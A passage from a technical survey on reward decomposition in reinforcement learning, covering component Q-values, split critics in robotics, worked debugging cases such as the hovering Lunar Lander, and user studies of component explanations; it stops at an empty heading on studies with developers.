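Component Q-values better show whether the agent has learned the consequences of its behaviour. If the critic predicts no crash penalty in a state where the lander usually crashes, the prediction is wrong, and changing the crash weight is unlikely to be the right fix. Influence is more useful when the predictions look sound and the designer wants to know which component most affects the agent's actions. MacGlashan and colleagues plot influence along a single trajectory to find when a different component becomes dominant, and average it over many states to see how the components' relative influence changes during training.

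A reward difference explanation is more direct when the designer has a particular alternative in mind. For a push of 0.6 compared with no push, the entries are −0.6 for staying upright, +7.2 for forward progress and −1.2 for energy. Influence is easier to use when actions are continuous because it needs no second action. For agents with a short list of actions, the researchers suggest measuring the change in the actor's probabilities instead.

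A designer who wants both measures needs to record the following:

- **The reward from each component at every step**, before weighting, along with the weights. The agent's stored experience must also keep these numbers separate, or the critic can't learn from them.
- **How each episode ended.** If the code stopped it at a time limit, the recorded return leaves out rewards that the critic correctly expected.
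- **Every component Q-value for the actions the agent took**, including the entropy bonus.
- **The gradient of each component Q-value with respect to the action**, or saved copies of the networks from which to calculate it later.
- **The critic's prediction error for each component**, which would have revealed the trouble with Ant.

Predictions and returns must also refer to the same behaviour. SAC's critic predicts returns for an actor that picks its actions partly at random, whereas evaluation runs normally use the actor's average action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore left the randomness on when they collected episodes to check predictions of the landing reward. The recorded returns also have to be discounted, because the critic's predictions are.

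### Separate critics in robotics

Robotics researchers have since widely adopted separate critics, mostly to make agents learn better. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) used a version of SAC with one Q-function for each reward term. Like SAC-D, this version can treat the entropy bonus as another term. A two-armed robot on wheels learned tasks such as wiping a whiteboard and sweeping rubbish into a bag. After 50 minutes of real-world practice on each task, it succeeded in seven to nine out of ten attempts.

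Their method also identifies which parts of the action affect each reward term and hides the other parts from that term's Q-function. This simplifies learning, but a designer who measured influence would get exactly zero for every hidden part. The hiding is based on immediate rewards, so it could hide a part that affects the term only later. Hu and colleagues found that separate Q-functions beat a single one during pre-training in simulation, but they didn't test the split on its own in the real-world stage.

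Many other robots learn with PPO, whose critic normally estimates the value of a state and doesn't take the action as an input. Splitting that critic gives an estimate of the return from each component, but its outputs have no slope with respect to the action, so the influence metric can't be computed. PPO updates the actor using *advantages*, which estimate how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted.

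Some PPO systems group the reward components and give each group its own critic. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) has four groups, covering the task, the style of movement, smoothness and what happens after the robot stands up. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) has three, for walking, using the arm and timing the footsteps. It rescales the advantages from each critic to a standard size before adding them. If one group's advantages are typically around 10 and another's around 0.1, both end up around 1. After rescaling, the designer's relative weights for the groups no longer apply, and the critics' outputs no longer add up to the quantity the actor is improving.

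In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) avoid this by rescaling all the advantages by the same factor. Their algorithm, GCR-PPO, has one critic output per component and calculates how each component would change the actor. Two components conflict if their changes point more than 90 degrees apart. The average number of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.15 for a quadcopter to about 31 for a robot that walks while handling objects. Designers can also use these conflicts as a diagnostic to see which terms of a reward work against each other.

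When a task component conflicts with a component that only encourages smooth or efficient movement, GCR-PPO removes the conflicting part of the second component's update. If the two pull equally hard in opposite directions, an ordinary agent stops at the compromise the weights imply, but GCR-PPO keeps moving in the direction of the task. A designer who uses GCR-PPO therefore has to remember that the written weights no longer fully describe the trade-off. CAGrad does not favor the task in this way in SAC-D, because it affects only the critic's predictions.

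| Change in reward compared with PPO | 13 standard tasks | Two custom sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One critic output per component, conflicts left alone | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| GCR-PPO | +4.6% | +41.2% |

The first row is consistent with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that splitting the critic can be harmful without further changes. GCR-PPO did better than PPO on 10 of the 13 standard tasks, though many of the differences were small. In the worst case, training took 54% longer.

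Other comparisons provide less evidence about the critic's effect. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains two actors, one for an arm and one for its gripper, with a shared critic that has separate outputs for the task and the grasp. The paper presents the split as a way to cope with noisy real-world observations. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) compared one critic with two on a humanoid robot. The two runs also differed in how the actor learned, the training schedule and the reward weights, so, as Yardımcı acknowledges, the result can't isolate the effect of the critic.

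*Strategy Masking* (2025) controls an agent's behaviour by multiplying each component Q-value by an adjustable number when the agent picks an action, either during or after training. Setting a component's number to 0 after training makes the agent choose the action with the highest Q₋ᵢ, which puts the first approximation to influence into practice. A designer could use this to see how the agent behaves without a component, although the remaining Q-values still describe the old policy.

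### Other ways to attribute a choice

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses the word "influence", but for a different quantity. It trains an extra model for each source of reward c, with the target

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ maxₐ′ U_c(s′, a′)

The absolute value makes rewards and penalties count equally, and each model uses its own best next action. The result shows how large the rewards or penalties from one source could be from a given state, even though the agent may not take the actions that lead to them. For the hopping robot, a model of the upright reward would give a high value for every push, as the component Q-value does.

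Other methods measure which observations mattered, such as the robot's tilt or its speed. They use *Shapley values*, which divide a result among several inputs according to what each adds, on average, over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found a problem similar to the gap between component value and influence. Applying Shapley values to an agent's value function produced explanations unrelated to how the agent behaved or performed, but applying them to the policy showed how each observation contributed to the agent's decisions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) develops the mathematics and meaning of these explanations. A designer could learn from them that the robot pushed hard because it was moving slowly, but not which reward component made a hard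 push worthwhile.

The previous section mentioned splitting a Q-value by time step. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) is similar. It predicts the outcome of an action at each future step up to a chosen limit, including for actions the agent rejected. Ruggeri argues that this also helps designers adjust the reward.

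## Finding and fixing a fault from a component breakdown

A designer who has logged component Q-values, influence and recorded returns can use them to trace a fault to its cause. A sensible order of work is:

1. Describe the unwanted behaviour and measure it with the task metric.
2. Find the states where it begins.
3. In those states, compare the component values and influence for the action the agent took and the action the designer wanted.
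4. Form a hypothesis about the cause and look for a cheap way to check it.
5. Change one thing.
6. Retrain, and compare the old and new agents on the task metric.

The return alone is a poor guide at the first step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking success, constraint violations and each reward component alongside it. A high return with little success is a common warning sign. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) turns this into an automatic rule that raises a flag when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. The rule gives false alarms in some environments and doesn't apply to walking tasks, which have no yes-or-no measure of success.

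For the second step, the designer can plot influence along one trajectory, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the two-legged robot on difficult terrain. Forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit but recovered. After the second, it could no longer move forward, and the falling penalty had more influence because the robot stood still to avoid falling. The researchers suggest that the agent may need to explore more if the obstacle there is passable.

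### The hovering lander

The lander from the first section hovers over the pad. The designer picks a state where it starts to hover and compares hovering with descending.

| | Landing | Crash | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover (taken) | 2 | −1 | −12 | −11 |
| Descend (wanted) | 20 | −35 | −6 | −21 |
| Difference | −18 | +34 | −6 | +10 |

The agent hovers because its estimated return for descending includes −35 from crashes. The −35 could have several causes, so lowering the crash penalty may not be the right fix. Ignoring discounting, it implies a crash risk of about 35% if the penalty is 100 points, but only 3.5% if the penalty is 1,000.

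With a simulator, the designer can check the prediction before retraining. They reset the lander to this state, make it descend for one step, let the current policy take over, and count the crashes over 100 runs. The Q-value of descending is meant to predict what happens in these runs.

| Crash penalty | Crashes in 100 runs | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 35 | The agent can't land well yet | More practice at landing, for instance by starting episodes near the pad |
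| 100 | 1 | The prediction is wrong | Check the state features and the critic's errors |
| 1,000 | 3 or 4 | The penalty may be too heavy | Work out what crash risk the designer would accept, then adjust the weight |

Only the case in the last row requires a change to the reward. Whatever the designer changes, a single training run is weak evidence of the effect, because results vary from run to run. When MacGlashan and colleagues tested a changed weight, they used ten runs for each version.

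### A feature missing from the state

In the first of three case studies, MacGlashan and colleagues examined a Lunar Lander agent that already landed successfully. They plotted each component's predicted value against the return the agent went on to receive. Most predictions matched well, but the landing prediction flattened near the end of the episode while the actual return kept rising.

The simulator waits for many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward. The agent's observations don't change during the wait, so they don't indicate how soon the reward will come. Suppose the reward is 100 and γ is 0.99. Over the last 25 steps, the correct value rises from about 79 to 100. A critic that receives the same observation at every step has to predict the same value at every step. The best such prediction is about 89, which is typically wrong by about 6 points.

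The researchers added one feature, the number of steps since the lander's velocities all fell below 0.001, divided by 40. To test it, they collected 2,000 trajectories from the original agent and trained two networks to predict the landing return, one with the new feature and one without. The table shows how well the networks predicted the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings.

| | Original features | With the new feature |
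|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 5.61 | 1.05 |
| Correlation with the actual return | 0.52 | 0.996 |

The experiment shows that the diagnosis was right, though it tested predictions and not whether the lander flew better. A larger landing reward would not have helped, because doubling the reward would also have doubled the error.

### Crash predictions above zero

A crash can only subtract points, so the crash component should never have a positive Q-value. But after the agent learned to land, its crash predictions drifted above and below zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found similar impossible values in their Lunar Lander agent.

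If the estimate for the next state is +3 and the lander doesn't crash on the current step, the target is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, and the mistake passes back to the earlier state. MacGlashan and colleagues used their knowledge of the reward to cap the target:

target = min(0, r_crash + γQ_crash(s′, a′))

The target in the example is then 0. They also added a training penalty for any crash prediction above 0 and applied similar limits to the engine costs and the landing reward.

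With these limits, the crash predictions stayed negative and the breakdown made sense, though the agent learned no better or worse than before. The problem is most pronounced in the published plot because the researchers had cut the agent's stored experience from a million steps to 20,000. Changing the crash weight would again have been the wrong fix, because a smaller weight would have shrunk the real penalty along with the false values.

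### A penalty that kept the robot standing still

The third case does involve the reward. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a robot that moves at random is much more likely to fall than to walk. Early in training, the robot can learn to avoid falling by standing still, and then it never learns to walk.

In the plots, the falling penalty at first had far more influence than forward progress, and the order reversed as the agents improved. Predicted and actual returns for forward progress both started near zero, which means that the robot often wasn't moving and wasn't predicted to move.

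MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight of the falling penalty near zero and raised it to its normal value of 1 during training. Over the first 200,000 training steps, agents trained this way made significantly more forward progress than agents with a constant weight. The constant-weight agents also learned to walk eventually, so raising the weight gradually mainly saved training time.

The published schedule needs care. After a short warm-up, the weight at training step *t* is

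w(t) = tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100)).

The researchers describe a weight that gets close to 1 after a million steps, but this formula reaches 0.96 after about 5,000 steps. Anyone who reuses the formula should plot the weight first.

Other robotics teams have used the same remedy. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that learned to stand still because this kept several penalties low. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses two stages, first with task rewards alone and then with rewards for the style of behaviour added. The method stores both kinds of reward with each piece of experience, so the agent can reuse first-stage experience in the second stage. It worked best when the agent could learn the task but the behaviour rewards discouraged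 the exploration it needed.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that abrupt changes to the reward can disrupt the critic's learning or leave the agent optimised for an intermediate goal, and it recommends measuring the final task metric throughout. Learning a separate value for each component reduces the disruption to the critic. An ordinary critic has to relearn its total whenever a weight changes, but SAC-D's critic predicts each component before weighting, so its predictions only have to change as the agent's behaviour does.

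### When a new weight hides the fault

Two of the three faults were outside the reward function, and in the third the final weights were already correct. A designer who responded to each problem by changing weights would have made the reward worse or left the cause in place, although a new weight sometimes seems to fix the problem.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of agents with deliberate faults. One environment is a small grid with a large treasure worth 10 and small ones worth 1. The planned faults include clipping, which makes the large treasure count the same as a small one, and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99.

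Suppose the agent can reach a small treasure on its second step or the large one on its sixth, and either ends the episode.

| | Reward used in training for the large treasure | Value of heading for it | Value of heading for the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 9.51 | 0.99 |
| Rewards clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.3 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Both faults make the agent take the small treasure, and both give the large one a low value in the breakdown. The designer can tell them apart by looking at the rewards used in training. At γ = 0.3, making the large treasure 13 times as valuable would send the agent towards it, and the problem would seem solved. But from one step further away, the treasure would have to be over 41 times as valuable. With clipping, no increase would help, because the code would cut the reward back to 1.

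In the proposed benchmark, called EvalXRL, a language model that writes code tries to repair each agent, sometimes with the help of an explanation method such as reward decomposition. The score is

(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken),

limited to between 0 and 1. If a broken agent scores 2, a healthy one 10 and the repaired one 8, the repair scores 0.75. An explanation method gets credit only for improving on the repairs made without it.

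Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, because it draws attention to something that is true but isn't the cause of the fault. The low value of the large treasure is a good candidate for such a distraction. They have published the study's design without results.

### How a breakdown can mislead

Component Q-values depend on the current policy, so a large negative value doesn't necessarily mean that a penalty is too heavy, though a designer might read it that way. Suppose a walking robot comes to a ditch, and stepping forward has a value of 5 for progress and −60 for falling. The −60 reflects this robot's tendency to fall into ditches. Under the same reward, a robot that had learned to jump might have values of 150 and −5. MacGlashan and colleagues list this dependence on the policy among the limits of their method.

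The values can also be wrong even if their total is right. If the true values are 10 for progress and −10 for energy, a critic that has learned 30 and −30 still gets the correct total of 0. The agent may behave well even though both numbers in the explanation are three times too large. For actions the agent takes, the designer can find the error by comparing the values with recorded returns. An action the agent always rejects has no recorded returns, so the designer has to make the agent take it, as with the descending lander.

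When reward components overlap, the way a breakdown divides credit among them depends on how the designer wrote the reward. Suppose a car swerves to avoid a crash. Crashing would lose it 10 points for the collision and 10 for damage, while swerving loses it 15 for lateness. The breakdown lists +10, +10 and −15, so lateness is the largest component in magnitude. If the reward had one crash penalty of 20 points, the car would make the same choice, but the crash component would be the largest. If a designer thought the damage component was redundant and deleted it, the car would crash, since the remaining 10-point penalty is smaller than the 15 points lost for lateness.

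*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* notes that the hybrid reward architecture helps learning when the components depend on largely separate parts of the state. Such components are probably also easier to interpret.

A breakdown shows only the components that someone wrote into the reward function. Suppose a delivery robot cuts across a flower bed, and its reward covers only time and battery use. The breakdown will correctly show that the shortcut saves both, but it won't show the damage to the flowers. The designer has to notice the damage by watching the robot or by measuring the damage separately.

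*What Broke & Why* (2026) proposes recognising missing components by their symptoms. The designer removes terms from a reward one at a time, retrains, and records what goes wrong in a table. In its example from training a language model, excessive searching suggests that the reward has no penalty for searches, and a rising reward with falling accuracy suggests that the check for correct answers is missing or too weak. The evidence for the second entry is strong, but the first still needed an experiment that had been paused. Such a table can't cover a term that nobody has thought of.

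Too many components are also a problem. Lunar Lander has nine, so the version with four actions has 36 component Q-values in every state. Designers can sort components by influence or combine related ones, but a combined value can hide a conflict. For example, if smoothness contributes +5 and posture −5, a single "style" component would be 0.

Finally, repeating the procedure many times can cause reward overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm and does badly with others. The designer of the walking robot could have cut the falling penalty permanently and seen faster progress. But an algorithm that explores better might never have needed the cut, and with the smaller penalty it would learn to take more risks than the designer wanted. Reducing the penalty on a temporary schedule avoids this because the full penalty returns. Testing the finished reward with an algorithm or settings not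 used in the tuning also helps.

### Splitting the value by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* uses *temporal reward decomposition* to split estimated future reward by time step. The critic has one output for each of the next N steps and a final output for all later steps.

In the paper's example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. With γ at 0.95, the Q-value is 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up. Breaking these values down by step shows where the difference comes from.

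| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes would be worth 4 without discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner. A designer who wanted the drone to choose the chest should check the discount factor before changing a coin's value.

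The algorithm computes training targets for the outputs by multiplying the predictions for the next state by γ and moving each one a step later. It puts the reward just received in the first place and adds the last two predictions together. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the predictions for the next state are 0, 2 and 0 for the first three steps and 5 for the rest. The targets are then 1, 0, 1.8 and 0.9 × (0 + 5) = 4.5. They add up to 7.3, the same as the ordinary target of 1 + 0.9 × 7. Every output uses the next action with the highest total, as in the corrected update for components.

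The researchers added these outputs to existing agents for three Atari games and retrained them. The retrained agents did at least as well as the originals, with scores of 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. These scores come from one training run per game. Training was about 10% slower.

In another game, Seaquest, the method compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came slightly sooner with firing, and after that the two predictions were the same. The agent would lose very little by waiting, since it would probably fire soon afterwards anyway.

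Knowing only when an agent expects rewards doesn't tell people what the rewards are for. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for four goals. With a chart and written summary of the expected rewards over time, participants identified the goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did best, at 50.5%, on the agent trained to lose a life quickly, the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance.

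A breakdown by both time and component would give more to go on. Ruggeri's method, temporal policy decomposition, allows this by writing the Q-value as

Q(s, a) = Σₕ γʰ Σₖ wₖRₕ,ₖ(s, a),

where Rₕ,ₖ is the reward expected from component k after h steps. The method can also predict events that earn no reward. The designer of the delivery robot could ask how likely it is to be in the flower bed at each future step, without first adding flowers to the reward. They would still have to think of asking.

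The limit on future steps can leave out much of the value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a breakdown of 40 steps could leave out up to 67 points of value, and it would need 459 steps to guarantee leaving out less than 1 point. This is the worst case, but it matters for tasks where the main reward comes at the end.

### Finding what each component depends on

A prediction that went flat revealed the missing feature in Lunar Lander. Lu and colleagues look more directly at which parts of the state each component uses. They started with an ordinary reward decomposition agent for Gopher, a game in which a farmer fills holes and catches gophers. A heat map of the image areas that influenced the Q-value for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes because the agent has earned a reward, so the network had linked the reward to its effect rather than its cause.

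Their method, *causal state distillation*, learns a mask for each component, which hides parts of the agent's internal description of the state. Training encourages four things:

- What remains must be enough to predict the component's reward or choose good actions.
- Each mask should keep as little as possible.
- Masks for different components should have little in common.
- Irrelevant details, such as the scoreboard, should not affect the description. The researchers alter these details in the image and train the network to give nearly the same description as before.

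One version, R-Mask, trains the masks to predict rewards. The other, Q-Mask, requires the agent to estimate its component Q-values from the masked state alone.

| Game | Version | Share of the state kept | Same action as with the full state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | R-Mask | 11% | 85% | 14.5 |
| Gopher | Q-Mask | 78% | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask | 44% | 66% | 27.9 |
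| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-Mask | 0.03% | Not reported | 19.8 |

R-Mask worked well in Gopher, where its masks picked out the farmer and the gopher, and 11% of the state was enough to reproduce most of the agent's choices. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masked state led to a different action about a third of the time, so the masks were hiding information that affected the agent's choice. Dropping the requirements that masks be small and separate raised agreement between actions chosen from the masked and full states to 88%, but the masks then kept 93% of the state and explained very little.

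Ms. Pac-Man is harder partly because its rewards depend on one another. Eating an energy pill earns 1 point and makes it possible to eat ghosts for 5 points each, so the pill matters to the ghost component as well as its own. Lu and colleagues found that this dependence made the reward predictions less accurate, and they expect large numbers of components to cause problems too. Q-Mask did better in a small grid with a monster and a treasure, where its masks matched the known causes more closely than R-Mask's. The method is therefore most reliable when the causes are few and easy to separate, but designers need it least in those cases.

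## What user studies show about component explanations

An accurate component breakdown improves a reward function only if the designer can use it to choose a better reward function. Most user studies of these explanations have tested outcomes that are easier to measure. The table shows four outcomes a study could measure, with the hovering lander from the previous section as the example.

| Outcome | What the participant does | How to mark the answer |
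|---|---|---|
| Predicting an action | Says what the lander will do next | Compare it with what the lander does |
| Describing priorities | Says whether fuel or crashing matters more to its choice | Compare it with the weights or component values |
| Spotting a fault | Says what is wrong with the agent | Compare it with the known fault |
| Writing a better reward | Changes the reward so that the lander lands | Train agents on the new reward and count landings |

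The first three outcomes measure understanding, and the last measures design. A person can do well on one and badly on another. Anyone who watches the lander hover for a minute can predict that it will keep hovering, without knowing why. Someone who knows that it hovers because of the expected crash penalty still has to work out whether that penalty is too large and, if so, what it should be.

### Reward bars in a strategy game

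*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested component explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of the participants, 97 had played at least 10 hours of real-time strategy games, the type of game used in the study.

The researchers built a simple game on a map divided into four quadrants. At each decision, the agent must attack one quadrant. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. Its first attack, for example, earned 21 points for damaging an enemy and 100 for destroying it. After destroying something, the agent moves to a new map with its remaining health.

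The reward has six components, which cover damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The study used two kinds of explanation:

- **Reward bars** showed the component Q-values for each possible attack. With six components and four attacks, that makes 24 bars per decision.
- **Saliency maps** highlighted the objects that most affected those values. To make them, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how far the values moved.

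The four groups saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of the same 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it attacked and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25% each, adding small bonuses for further details and deducting a little for errors.

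| Comparison of description scores | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations vs. neither | 0.005 |
| All who saw bars vs. all who didn't | 0.012 |
| All who saw maps vs. all who didn't | 0.086 |

Participants who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Those who saw only the bars didn't do significantly better than those who saw no explanation, although the two groups with bars did better than the two without. The *p*-values may be somewhat too low, because the researchers randomised whole sessions but analysed participants as if each had been assigned individually.

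The descriptions also differed in content. The table shows four ideas that some groups mentioned more than others.

| Idea in the description | People who mentioned it | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars |
| It takes future decisions into account | 13 | 9 had seen bars |
| It expects penalties that it shouldn't | 8 | 8 had seen bars |
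| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen maps |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because the tutorial described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. A participant who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its future score may have been repeating the tutorial.

The third row concerns a real fault, which Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". The trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Yet its component values often included large penalties for harming friends, even when the action was an attack on an enemy. This happened because the learning algorithm, Sarsa, includes the effects of random exploration in its values. During training, the agent made at least a tenth of its decisions at random, so it sometimes attacked its friends. The same flaw made little difference in Cliffworld, but here it made the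 explanation wrong about the trained agent.

All eight participants who noticed the agent's paranoia had seen the reward bars, but people without bars had little chance of noticing it, because the fault was in the agent's predicted values and hardly showed in its behaviour. About half of the 124 participants saw bars, and only about one in eight of that half mentioned the paranoia. Nobody had asked them to look for faults, and more might have mentioned it if asked directly.

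### Predictions and overload

The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next target, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. Participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so they could benefit only from what they had learned earlier.

The results varied greatly between decisions. At one decision, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere when it could have protected a friend from an enemy tank. Of the 19 people who predicted this, 13 had seen reward bars. At another decision, the agent's own health was crucial. The maps showed this better than the bars, and everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement.

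On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People without explanations could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. One complained that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor for movement".

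The timings also suggest overload. Compared with people without explanations, people with both explanations spent more extra time at every decision than the bars group and the maps group combined. They also hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Judging an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues ran two online studies in 2022 on whether component explanations help people judge an agent's priorities. One used a simulated motorway and had 127 participants after screening, and the other used Ms. Pac-Man and had 159.

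They combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarises an agent's behaviour by showing its most important moments. On the motorway, a state counts as important if the Q-values of the best and worst actions differ greatly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the method compares the best and second-best actions instead, because the game has redundant actions that the agent never uses. Half of the participants saw states chosen this way, and the rest saw states picked at random from the agent's runs. In each group, some saw short videos of the states, and others saw still images with reward bars.

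Participants compared pairs of reward components, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it treated both equally. In both studies, people who saw bars answered significantly more questions correctly, whichever videos the researchers compared them with. All *p*-values were below 0.02 for the motorway and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man.

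The summary was less useful. Among people who saw videos, it improved accuracy in Ms. Pac-Man but not on the motorway, where the researchers suggest there were too few different behaviours to show. Among people who saw bars, choosing the important states made no significant difference overall in either study, though it may have helped when two priorities were close, as they were in two cases.

| Agent | Random states, video | Important states, video | Random states, bars | Important states, bars |
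|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that gets 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly prefers ghosts to pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The bars raised people's scores above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers for the car, but not for the Ms. Pac-Man agent. The researchers picked out these cases after finding no overall difference, so these results are better treated as ideas to test in another study.

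Septon and colleagues also acknowledge that the test suited reward bars unusually well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they based the correct answers on each agent's Q-values and actions over several games, and the bars showed the same kinds of Q-values. The bars also came from the update in which each component picks its own next action, a flaw that matters more to a designer tracing a particular behaviour than to someone ranking priorities.

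For a designer, the Ms. Pac-Man results are more relevant than the motorway results. In the motorway study, participants mainly had to work out the order of the reward values, which a designer already knows from writing them. In Ms. Pac-Man, one agent got 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, but it still concentrated on normal pills because the maze has so many. The reward values alone would suggest the wrong priority, while a component Q-value also includes how often the agent expects to collect each reward.

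*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combined reward decomposition with explanations that show what might have happened if the agent had taken another action. In two studies, people who saw both kinds of explanation identified the agent's preferences significantly better than people who saw only one. When the researchers chose which states to show by how often they occurred, people who saw only one kind sometimes did no better than guessing. The choice of states seems more important here than in the study by Septon and colleagues.

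### Explaining the reward function itself

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah (2021) planned to compare six techniques for explaining a reward function to someone working with a robot. Three describe the reward itself, by listing every feature and weight, listing only some of them, or grouping features into broader concepts called *abstractions*. The other three show the reward's effect on behaviour, through example trajectories, summaries of important states or reward decomposition.

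They also planned four tests of understanding. Participants would explain the robot's decisions in their own words, pick out and weight the relevant features, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the best behaviour themselves.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that as the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Listing the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions ranked next for understanding and were associated with a lower workload for complex rewards. Reward decomposition was among the techniques that did worse than both, if the experiment kept to its planned list.

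A follow-up study, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023), examined how much detail an abstraction should keep. It used two measures of understanding. One, *feature ranking*, compares a person's ranking of the features with the true ranking. The score is the number of pairwise rankings that the two orders share, divided by the number of different pairwise rankings that appear in either. For example, if the true order is crash, landing, fuel, and the person swaps the last two, the orders share two pairwise rankings, "crash above landing" and "crash above fuel". Four different ones appear in total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

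*Best demonstration* scores the behaviour that a person thinks the reward favours:

BD = 1 − (best return − person's return) / (best return − worst return)

If the best possible route returns 10, the worst returns −5 and the person's route returns 7, the score is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8.

In the first experiment, participants planned a route across a 5×5 grid whose cells had rewards between −1 and 1. They saw a heat map that merged the cells into one to eight regions. Merging introduces *distortion*, the average squared error when someone predicts a cell's reward from its region. For example, if cells worth 0.2 and 0.6 share a region, the best single prediction is 0.4, and the distortion is 0.04. *Complexity* is how much information about the cells the map keeps, in bits. A second experiment used rewards based on colours. Participants also rated their workload on NASA's six-question Task Load Index.

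Each experiment had 45 participants after exclusions. The colour results come from the conference version, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2024). The table shows correlations between the properties of the maps and participants' results.

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
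| Grid, changing gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, changing gradually | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, changing in jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The link between distortion and understanding is clear for the grid but weaker for colours, and the workload results are less consistent. A designer who groups ten components into three to make a chart easier to read should therefore check how much the grouping hides. The "style" component in the previous section is a severe case of distortion because it hid a conflict between smoothness and posture.

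Best demonstration is closer to a designer's problem than feature ranking, because it tests whether people can tell which behaviour a given reward favours. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) analysed several measures of agreement between a person's reward and an agent's, and found two separate parts, one for features and weights and one for the resulting policies. Experts in the Hungry Thirsty study knew all four of their reward numbers exactly, but half still submitted a reward that failed in one of the layouts. So although listing the weights helps a robot's user, a designer who already knows them needs help working out their consequences.

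### Studies with developers

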